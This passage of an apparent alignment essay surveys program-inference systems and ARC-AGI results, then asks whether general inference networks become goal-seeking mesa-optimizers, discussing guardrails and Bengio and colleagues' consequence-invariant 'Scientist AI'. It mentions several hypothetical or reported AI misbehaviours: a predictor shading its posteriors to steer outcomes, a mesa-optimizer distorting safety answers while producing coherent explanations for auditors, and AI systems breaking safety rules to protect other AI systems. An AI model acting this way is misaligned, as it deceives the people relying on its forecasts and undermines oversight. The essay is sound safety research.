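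Levin tree search uses a *policy*, which gives a probability to each possible next step. The probability π of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the algorithm explores partial sequences in increasing order of d/π, where d is the number of steps so far. According to *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023), the algorithm is guaranteed to explore at most 1 + d/π sequences before it reaches a solution with length d and probability π.

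To prove the bound, let c be the value of d/π for the solution. Every sequence the algorithm explores before the solution has a d/π of at most c, so every endpoint of the explored region has a probability of at least its length divided by c. The endpoints' probabilities add up to at most 1, so their lengths add up to at most c. Each explored sequence apart from the empty one lies on the path to some endpoint, and the path to an endpoint of length d contains d such sequences. The algorithm therefore explores at most c + 1 sequences.

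With 30 operations to choose from, a policy that gives the right one a probability of 0.5 at each of ten steps leads to a solution within 10,241 sequences. If the policy gives the right operation a probability of only 0.001 at one step, the limit rises to about 5 million, which is still manageable. The logarithm of d/π, where d is the solution's length and π is the probability the policy gives it, is log₂(1/π) + log₂ d, which has the same form as Levin's Kt. The first term is the number of bits needed to specify the solution with the policy's help, and the second adds a small amount for its length.

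Orseau and colleagues tested the method on planning puzzles rather than program synthesis. Their policy multiplied many simple predictions, each based on a small part of the puzzle, such as the cells next to the player. With this policy, the search solved random Rubik's cubes after exploring a few hundred positions, while earlier machine-learning approaches needed hundreds of thousands. On a sliding-tile puzzle, it solved every test case in a fraction of a second, while a version with a neural network as the policy failed on most of them. Training produced these narrow heuristics, but people wrote the search that used them.

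### Training on random programs

*Solomonoff induction* is an ideal form of inference over programs. It gives every ℓ-bit program for a universal computer a weight of 2^(−ℓ). It then keeps the programs whose output begins with the data so far and predicts the next symbol by their weighted vote. No computer can carry it out exactly, because that would require solving the halting problem.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and had the networks predict the output one symbol at a time, up to 256 symbols. The language is universal, so in principle no computable family of tasks is more varied. It has about 8 × 10^16 programs of twenty instructions. In practice most random programs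 produce dull output, so the researchers changed the sampling to make interesting programs 137 times more common. They prove that the predictor stays universal after such a change under mild conditions, including that every program keeps a probability above zero.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also prove that a network with unlimited capacity and data would converge to the ideal predictor if training succeeded and the limits on program length and running time were gradually relaxed. Measuring how close a real network comes is difficult because nobody can compute the ideal predictions, so they compared the networks' loss with an upper bound on the ideal predictor's total loss. This loss is at most the number of bits needed to specify one program that generates the sequence, which is about 28 bits for ten equally likely instructions. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound, even though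 the bound is calculated from the program and the networks saw only the output. But many programs can generate the same output, and each of them lowers the ideal loss, so the bound is loose and the networks' remaining distance from the ideal is unknown.

On simpler data, the researchers could measure how far the networks' predictions were from exact Bayesian ones. The data were binary sequences in which the probability of the next symbol depends on a varying number of previous symbols, and a tree specifies how far back to look. The test allowed trees of depth up to 24, and there are already 458,330 trees of depth up to five. An algorithm called context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian prediction. After training on these sequences, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM, a type of recurrent network, matched the algorithm on 6,000 test sequences.

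Grau-Moya and colleagues take the transformer's match with context tree weighting as a sign that it implements a Bayesian mixture over trees. But context tree weighting combines the predictions from shorter and longer contexts recursively, without listing the trees, so a network could match it without comparing trees. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the LSTMs did best and the transformers failed. A transformer of ordinary depth also can't, in a single pass, simulate each step of candidate programs that run for up to 1,000 steps.

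Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how large a predictor's errors can be on data that its training prior rarely generates. They consider a predictor whose expected total loss is at most η bits above the ideal. For a source with prior probability w, its total squared error is at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The ideal predictor has only the first term. If w is 2^(−20) and η is 0.01, the first term inside the brackets is 20 and the second is about 10,500. Li and Teng show that errors of this size can occur. Suppose an opening string turns up once in a million sequences, and the predictor guesses 50/50 for the next 10,000 symbols after it. This adds at most about 0.01 bits to the average loss, but if a source always begins with that string, the predictor always guesses 50/50 on those 10,000 symbols. Averaged over sources in proportion to their prior probability,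 the extra error is only of order η.

Random sampling may rarely produce the rules people care about. In experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues, transformers trained on random programs became only slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

### Writing a program or predicting the answer

The ARC puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, use rules that people designed. A puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of colored grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1.

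Li and colleagues trained the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on these puzzles in two ways. The *induction* version writes Python programs, and a hand-written loop runs each program on the examples and discards those that get any wrong. The *transduction* version predicts the output grid directly, cell by cell. For training data, the team wrote solutions to 100 to 160 puzzles and had other language models recombine them into up to 400,000 new puzzles. The table gives scores on the 400 puzzles of the public validation set in November 2024, with two guesses per puzzle.

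| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Write 20,000 programs and take a majority vote of those that fit | 38% |
| Predict the answer directly | 29.1% |
| Predict the answer, with extra training at test time and reranking | 43% |
| Write programs, then predict directly if none fits | 56.75% |
| Average person | 60.2% |

The combined score implies that at most about 24 percent of the puzzles were solved by both methods, so each solved many that the other missed. Different random starting weights did not change which puzzles suited which method. Writing programs worked better for counting, exact computation and rules that combine several ideas, while direct prediction worked better for perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

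Li and colleagues note that in theory this difference should disappear with unlimited training data, since transformers can approximate any function. The two versions had the same training data, starting network and architecture, so the form of the answer was enough to change what the networks learned. RobustFill had earlier found program writing to be better overall, but Li and colleagues found the two methods complementary on a richer set of rules. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on a public competition, supports this. The best entries that used only one method scored around 40 percent, and all the top entries combined both.

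The induction version depends heavily on how many programs it can test. With a few hundred samples, it solved 14 percent of the validation puzzles. If a network writes a correct program once in 5,000 attempts on average, its chance of finding at least one is 7 percent with 384 attempts and 98 percent with 20,000. About 9 percent of the programs that fit the examples still gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

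### Searching a space of codes

Macfarlane and Bonnet put the search inside the system but outside the learned weights. Their Latent Program Network has an *encoder*, which turns the example pairs into a list of 256 numbers that represents the rule, and a *decoder*, which applies that rule to a new grid. Before that step, gradient ascent adjusts the numbers to make the decoder more likely to produce the known outputs. The system compares the lists it finds against a criterion and keeps the best one.

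The first test was a simple task in which the network had to paste a pattern at a marked place. A small network trained with one gradient step of adjustment to its code solved 8.6 percent of cases with no adjustment at test time and 99.5 percent after 100 steps. Picking the best of 250 random codes near the encoder's guess solved only 10.2 percent, so using the gradient made the search far more efficient. A network trained without the adjustment reached 67.5 percent after 100 steps, which suggests that training with it had shaped the space of codes to suit the search at test time.

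On 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles outside the training distribution, a network with 178 million parameters solved 7.75 percent with little computation and 15.5 percent with about a thousand times as much. Adjusting all of a network's weights for each puzzle reached 16 percent. With a single pass, these networks solved about half as many puzzles as they did with further computation, an amortization gap like the one in variational autoencoders.

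### Compressing one puzzle at a time

CompressARC tests the connection between compression and general rules most directly. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, start from the idea that the shortest program that prints a whole puzzle, with the missing answer filled in freely, will probably fill in the right answer. Their system doesn't learn from other puzzles. For each puzzle it starts with a random network of 76,000 weights and trains it for 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes, to reproduce the grids it can see. The network turns a noisy code z into a full set of grids, and training minimizes

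KL(distribution of z ‖ standard noise) + bits to correct the network's errors on the known grids.

The first term is the amount of information in the code, as in a two-part code. In December 2025, this system solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles and 34.75 percent of the training puzzles.

In one puzzle, the correct answer colors each box according to its position: red for up, blue for down, green for right and yellow for left. After training, almost all the information in the code was in four of its 18 parts, which held the positions of the dividing lines and a table of which color goes with which direction. Pressure to shorten the code had produced something close to the rule a person would state.

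But the objective leaves out the weights, which training also adjusts for each puzzle. Liao and Gu argue that the code and the corrections account for most of the program's length. Yet a puzzle with four pairs of 10 by 10 grids and one answer missing takes only about 2,300 bits to store directly, while 76,000 weights would take 76,000 bits at even one bit each. So the result shows that compressing the code works well, but it doesn't show that the whole program is short. Liao and Gu also designed the network by hand to treat rotations, flips and color swaps alike, and they used the training puzzles to improve that design. An ordinary image network under the same conditions solved 0.75 percent of the puzzles.

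CompressARC also compresses without search inside the network. Liao and Gu supplied the search procedure, gradient descent, which looks for a short description. It finds a small table of colors and lines that does no searching itself and is specific to one puzzle.

Learning from more puzzles helps. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trains a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on the visible parts of all the training and evaluation puzzles. It solved 44 percent of the same evaluation set, but only 7 percent of the harder ARC-AGI-2.

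### Current scores and long reasoning

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has more complex puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the top entry in that year's competition solved 24 percent of the private evaluation set. They describe the year's main theme as the "refinement loop", which repeatedly improves a program for a single puzzle. Competition entries had a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles.

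General language models have since overtaken these specialized systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores above 90 percent on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, according to Alberto's commentary on the model's release, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

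In ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, the solver plays a game without instructions, so it must choose actions as well as infer rules. Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on September 3, 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the organizers' standard setup and 99.9 percent on a setup with OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context.

These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which accounts for an important part of their scores. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists single-shot models separately and shows reasoning models at several levels of effort. Their scores typically rise with more reasoning and then level off. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at its lower setting, which cost $200 per puzzle, and 87.5 percent at its higher one.

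GPT-5.6 Sol was also tested in two setups with its weights unchanged. It scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when the setup discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3 percent in OpenAI's own run, which kept the reasoning (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI's run also summarized old context, while the official setup dropped the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* credits part of the improvement to the summaries. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of memory and reasoning, and only on interactive games. No published score shows how the latest models would do on the static puzzles in a single pass.

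High scores may also depend on the type of puzzle being familiar. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 only matched its rivals on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. It stated the hidden rules of one game before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

### Learned search or supplied search

In most of these systems, programmers wrote the search procedure, such as the loop that tests Python programs, the ordering rule in Levin tree search, and the gradient steps in the Latent Program Network and CompressARC. Training supplied good proposals, a good starting point or a space that is easy to search.

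These networks might still search internally, since nobody has examined them closely enough to rule it out. But the benefit from external search is evidence against a thorough internal one. If Li and colleagues' network had searched well before writing a program, it would not have needed thousands of attempts to find one that fits two to five examples. If the encoder of the Latent Program Network had learned to search the space of codes, a hundred gradient steps would have added little. Both networks were trained on varied tasks and still left much of the search to be done externally. They were fairly small, however, and larger networks may do more of it internally.

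Language models that reason at length are the best candidates for learned search. Their developers let them write many steps but did not specify which hypotheses to try or when to drop one. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 translated some games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections during testing, which ARC Prize had not seen from a model before. If such a model writes down several rules, checks them against the examples and keeps the one that fits, it is searching over hypotheses.

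But this search takes place over thousands of passes through the network, with its intermediate results written as text. It depends on extra computation at test time, which the compression argument doesn't cover, and it gives little support to the claim that a network trained to answer in one pass will learn a search in its weights.

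## Why a general inference procedure need not pursue goals

In most of the program-inference systems, people wrote the search procedure. For compression to lead to goals, training would have to produce a search without people writing it, and that search would have to rank outcomes in the world. Neither follows from a procedure being general. Some general procedures give exact answers without comparing candidates, and a search can compare billions of candidates without ranking outcomes in the world.

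### Exact answers without a list of candidates

Ridge regression, which transformers came to imitate when they trained on enough tasks, is a general procedure of this kind. Suppose two features predict an outcome, and the noise and the prior on each slope all have variance 1. A dataset has two rows. The outcome is 5 when both features are 1, and it is 5 again when the first feature is 0 and the second is 1. The posterior means of the two slopes, a and b, then satisfy

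2a + b = 5 and a + 3b = 10.

Gauss–Jordan elimination solves such equations by adding multiples of one to another until each contains a single unknown. Subtracting half of the first equation from the second leaves 2.5b = 7.5, so b is 3 and a is 1. The same steps work for any dataset. The slopes (1, 3) have the highest posterior density, but the procedure never computes a density or evaluates any other pair.

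Variable elimination does something similar for networks of yes-or-no facts. Suppose the general has 20 officers below him in a chain, each reporting to the one above. As before, an officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior does and 0.3 if not. We learn only that the lowest officer has defected. The general and the other 19 officers could have defected or stayed loyal in 2^20 = 1,048,576 different combinations.

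Variable elimination works up the chain and carries only two numbers, the probability of the news if the current officer defected and its probability if he stayed loyal. These are 0.7 and 0.3 for the lowest officer's superior. One rank higher they are 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 and 0.42, and one rank above that they are 0.532 and 0.468. Reaching the general takes 19 updates, or 76 multiplications, and leaves the probability that he defected at almost exactly 0.5. The method evaluates two possibilities for each officer, so a broad definition of search might include it, but it never evaluates a complete pattern of who defected and who stayed loyal.

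Some inference problems may not have such a shortcut. If each officer answered to several superiors, variable elimination would have to track combinations of officers. In a dense enough network, it can become almost as slow as listing every pattern.

### Sampling without maximizing

Other general procedures handle whole hypotheses without looking for the best one. Markov chain Monte Carlo visits graphs in proportion to their posterior probability, so it spends time on mediocre graphs as well as good ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), in which Yoshua Bengio and others propose an AI system without goals, draws a similar distinction between reward maximization, which can settle on any one high-scoring answer, and reward matching, which is meant to find all of them.

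The difference affects safety. Suppose a theory with posterior probability 0.6 implies that an action is harmless, and a theory with probability 0.4 implies that it is harmful. A maximizer keeps the first theory and reports no danger, while a system that averages over samples reports a 40 percent chance of harm.

It is easy to turn a sampler into something close to a maximizer, however. Raising both scores to the tenth power before dividing by their sum changes a 60 to 40 split into 98 to 2. The paper notes that a change of this kind can turn GFlowNets, the systems that build causal graphs arrow by arrow, into approximate optimizers. A system can also pursue a goal by sampling. One that sampled battle plans in proportion to the victories they would bring would still be working toward victory.

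### Four meanings of "search"

People who disagree about whether trained networks search often use "search" differently. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires the objective to be explicit inside the system. They stress that whether a system qualifies depends on its internal algorithm, not on its results. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't optimizing anything, although the person who designed it was.

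Vendrov counts only the comparison of candidates as search, and treats it as a matter of degree. On this view, people solving hard problems barely search, because they weigh perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly and rely on analogies for the rest. Wentworth uses the word for any method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a high-scoring solution.

Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, divides optimization into two clusters in *Selection vs Control*, a response to Hubinger and colleagues. A selection process can try any option, gets feedback on each, and is judged only on its final output. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path through the world, and every decision along the way counts.

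The table applies the four definitions to Gauss–Jordan elimination, A\*, and a thermostat. Some entries are the writers' own classifications, and the others follow from their definitions.

| Definition | Gauss–Jordan elimination | A\* | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues: looks for options that score high on an explicit internal objective | No | Yes | No, although it stores a target temperature |
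| Vendrov: evaluates many candidates | No | Yes | No |
| Wentworth: solves a broad class of problems | Yes, for linear equations | Yes | No, it only regulates temperature |
| Demski: selection or control | Not selection | Selection | Control |

Demski would call Gauss–Jordan elimination control, because it can't test any options and has to produce one good answer from a description of the objective. This is odd, since elimination has no sensors and does not act on anything.

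The definition of search determines what each step of the argument must prove. On Wentworth's definition, a compact procedure that handles varied problems is a search, so the step from general procedure to search is almost automatic. But Gauss–Jordan elimination is then a search too, and it plainly has no goals. On the narrower definitions, search is closer to what people worry about, but proving that a general procedure is short doesn't show that it compares candidates. Using the broad definition to conclude that a procedure is a search, and a narrow one to conclude that it has goals, doesn't connect the two conclusions.

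Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap in a footnote. They are concerned about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives, which they consider reasonable, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

Demski's examples give a reason to doubt that optimization requires internal search. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is and compute its course from formulas, without comparing courses. Plants achieve complicated things in complicated environments, apparently without representing a target. Demski thinks that training could produce a system that optimizes powerfully in this way and is severely misaligned, but does not plan a betrayal. Finding no search inside a network would therefore not prove that it is harmless.

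### Scoring explanations and scoring outcomes

Search over hypotheses gives a reason to doubt that search is sufficient for pursuing goals. The same algorithm could search through causal graphs or military plans, but it would score the plans, and not the graphs, by what would happen if someone carried them out.

Suppose the posterior probability that the general has defected is 0.7. Keeping a traitor would lose ten battles, keeping a loyal general would lose none, and replacing the general would lose two in either case. Keeping him loses 0.7 × 10 = 7 battles on average, so a loyal adviser recommends replacing him. An adviser who secretly works for the enemy has the same posterior and recommends keeping him. Both advisers use two things that inference alone does not supply:

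- a model of the effects of their own outputs, in this case what will happen after each recommendation
- preferences over those effects.

A system can predict the effects of its announcements without having a goal. It could predict that announcing "0.7" will get the general dismissed, and that prediction would be just another forecast. The system would be acting as an agent if it announced 0.2 instead because that would keep the general in his post. Training for accurate posteriors discourages this, since the average penalty is 1.19 for announcing 0.2 and 0.61 for announcing 0.7. But the penalty applies only to the kinds of data that training covers.

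*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes goal-directedness as a broken symmetry, in which an agent prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier trained on the ordinary log-probability penalty has no such preference, but one trained with errors on one class counted twice does. If the probability of a defector is 0.7, for example, counting errors on defectors twice moves the output that minimizes the penalty from 0.7 to 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82. This is a very weak kind of preference, because the classifier doesn't model what its answer will cause.

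Chess programs have the features that the inference examples lack. Every move counts in the real game, and the program chooses its moves by comparing many of them in advance, so it uses selection for control. Demski regards such a system as clearly agent-like, and suspects that systems become agent-like somewhat before this point.

Compression gives little reason to expect a network that only reports posteriors to have the extra parts needed to pursue goals. A ranking of outcomes, for example, would lengthen the program without lowering the training penalty, which is close to Christiano's reason for doubting that the smallest circuit has goals of its own. But the ranking might add only a few bits if the network answers questions about the whole world, because such a network already needs a model of what follows from announcements.

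### Routines that accept any objective

Wentworth responded to the dispute over words by dropping "search" and describing the routine he expects. In his description, a compact network would have one or a few planning routines, which it would also use on the smaller parts of a problem. Such a routine would take a goal as input and work out how to reach it. People show that this is possible, since they can figure out how to do fairly arbitrary jobs.

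This would make it easier for a network trained for inference to come to pursue goals. Suppose a network finds the most probable causal graph by running A\* on the graph scores. The same routine would plan a campaign if it searched over plans instead of graphs and used expected losses instead of scores. A network that contained the routine would not have to learn planning from scratch. A change in training, or perhaps in the input, could give the routine a new objective.

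Whether the network then has a goal depends on the routine's role in it. In one possible design, the rest of the network formulates subproblems and passes them to the routine to solve. The objective changes with every call, so none of these objectives is the goal of the whole system. In another design, the whole system searches over future states of the world with one fixed objective and outputs the first step of the best plan. Compression might favor a shared routine in both cases, but only the fixed objective makes the system the dangerous kind of mesa-optimizer.

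A critic of Wentworth's argument doubted that current networks could learn to break problems down recursively. The critic expected developers to write the tree search by hand, which would be less alarming because everyone could see its objective. Wentworth answered that this would make it easy to "retarget the search", his proposal to find the objective inside a network and overwrite it with the one people want. But he added that researchers would have to rule out subtler searches in the rest of the network. Vendrov's limits on computing steps also make things harder for any routine that has to call itself.

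### Predicting people who plan

A network that only has to predict may still need planning machinery to make inferences about people. To estimate what an enemy commander will do next, it might search over the commander's possible actions and score each by how well its outcome would serve the commander's aims. Those aims are part of the network's hypothesis about the commander. The network's own output is still a probability, which training scores for accuracy.

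Hubinger and colleagues think that mesa-optimization is more likely when a task benefits from modeling people. A system that can reason about optimizers can probably reuse the same machinery to optimize, and predicting human behavior might require a process like human judgment, including internal motives. They also think a model of people may help with tasks that don't involve people, if people produced the training data. The argument is weak for a network that infers causal graphs from simulated tables, where there are no planners to model, and much stronger for a language model.

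Text can also lead to goals more directly, through imitation. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a language model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed. But if the input text describes goals, the model continues it as a person with those goals would, and simple surrounding code can carry out what the model writes. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation of human drives could explain some observed behavior, such as AI systems breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems. Neither route requires a short program to discover search, because the goals come from the people in the training data.

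### Learning algorithms that emerge in trained agents

Some readers saw an example of mesa-optimization in *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, Adam Scholl's 2020 report on an interview with DeepMind's director of neuroscience research. According to the report, Botvinick's group trained a recurrent network on a series of related tasks by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase reward. The network then began to behave like a second reinforcement-learning algorithm, which nobody had designed. The group concluded that memory, training by reinforcement learning, and a sequence of similar tasks are enough to produce this.

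One task came from experiments on monkeys. The network chose between two images, each with a chance of giving a reward that changed from time to time. The network kept improving after the researchers froze its weights, so the learning must have taken place in its activations.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was "extremely basic RL theory". If an agent doesn't know which option gives the most reward, the best policy must depend on what it has seen, so training for reward will produce a policy that explores and then exploits. Shah accepted that one could call this a separate learning algorithm, but didn't find it surprising. Another commenter agreed and added that the result was not evidence about the network's internal structure, which is how a mesa-optimizer is defined. A simple rule might be enough, such as choosing the image that gave the most reward over the last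 ten steps with 90 percent probability and picking at random otherwise.

Others pointed out that researchers in this field claim the networks learn more than a simple rule, namely to perform amortized Bayesian inference and keep the few summary numbers that the best decision depends on. *Meta-learned models of cognition*, a later paper that Botvinick co-wrote, relies on work showing that such training can construct Bayes-optimal learning algorithms.

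Suppose a network chooses between two images, each with a fixed chance of giving a reward, and starts with no idea of those chances. If one image has given a reward three times out of four and the other once out of two, the estimated chances are 4/6 and 2/4. Calculating them is inference, and it takes only four counts. The network's preference for reward comes from the reward signal and enters when it uses the estimates to choose an image. A network trained only to predict whether an image will give a reward could learn to keep the same counts without preferring either result. Botvinick's finding therefore supports the claim that varied tasks produce general learning procedures, but it does not show that such procedures come with goals.

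### Keeping inference networks free of goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. The paper claims that an AI system can cause the loss of human control only if it combines affordances (the range of actions open to it), goal-directedness and intelligence. The design restricts affordances and goal-directedness. The system can only output probabilities, and its training gives it no preferred outcome. It also has no persistent goals, although one could object that its fixed weights persist from one question to the next and could store a goal.

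Researchers have so far tested these inference methods only on theories for specific domains, short enough for networks much smaller than today's largest. People could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and carrying out its answers. The paper proposes a guardrail that uses the Scientist AI to estimate the probability of harm and withholds an answer if that probability exceeds a set threshold. A guardrail that checks another AI system has to be at least as capable as that system.

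Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the AI safety organization LawZero, develop the argument formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their central requirement is *consequence-invariant* training, in which the fixed dataset and the prior determine every update, and nobody rewards, ranks or selects a network for what happened after it released its predictions.

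Suppose forecasting a 99 percent chance that a bank will fail would cause a panic and make failure 99 percent likely, while forecasting 40 percent would leave the chance at 40 percent. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average penalty is 0.056 for the first and 0.673 for the second, so training on the results of released forecasts would favor the one that causes the panic. Training on simulated datasets, as with the causal-graph networks, avoids this problem because the network's answers do not affect the simulator. Bengio and colleagues allow later training runs to use observed results, but only as ordinary data. If several forecasts would each be accurate once released, surrounding code has to choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit.

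Bengio and colleagues also address imitation by relabelling the training text. If someone writes "I would do anything to avoid being shut down", the dataset records that this person wrote it. The network must separately estimate the probability that a claim in the text is true. The aim is for the network to treat human goals as evidence to explain. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the relabelling but do not give a finished algorithm.

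The guardrail compares the odds of harm in two cases, one where the system answers and one where it stays silent. If the probabilities of harm are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the logarithms of the odds differ by about 0.7, and the system withholds the answer if that difference is above the threshold.

Bengio and colleagues reply directly to the worry that a mesa-optimizer might arise anyway. For a serious harm, they argue, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, whatever the internal cause, and such predictors are rare. Their bound is

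probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points toward dangerous predictors.

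The compression argument applies most directly to R. If a harm required 40 false reports of safety, and each occurred independently in one random network out of a hundred, only one network in 10^80 would produce them all. But a single internal goal could produce all 40, and then R would depend on how common networks with such a goal are. In experiments on small networks, simple functions filled far more of parameter space than complex ones, so a simple but dangerous function might be much more common than multiplying the error probabilities suggests.

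The formal argument includes a term for this kind of distortion but doesn't specify its size. Bengio and colleagues note that the distortion can also improve safety, since a network whose initial answers are all near 50 percent rarely reports that a harm is very unlikely. They also concede that dangerous predictors would be less rare if the errors that matter for harm barely changed the training loss. They suggest testing whether signals available during training, such as gradients, predict which networks are dangerous.

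The system can also reason at run time. A part called the Explainer proposes statements in ordinary language, and the network estimates the probability that each is true and bases its answer on these statements. Auditors can check this reasoning. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a mesa-optimizer in the weights could produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They argue that it would either show up in the explanations or raise the training loss.

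The guarantees for the predictor do not cover misuse, honest errors from missing data, agents that other people build around the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. *AI Safety* treats the predictor as one component of a larger system. For example, if an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and independent verification and operational controls provide further checks.
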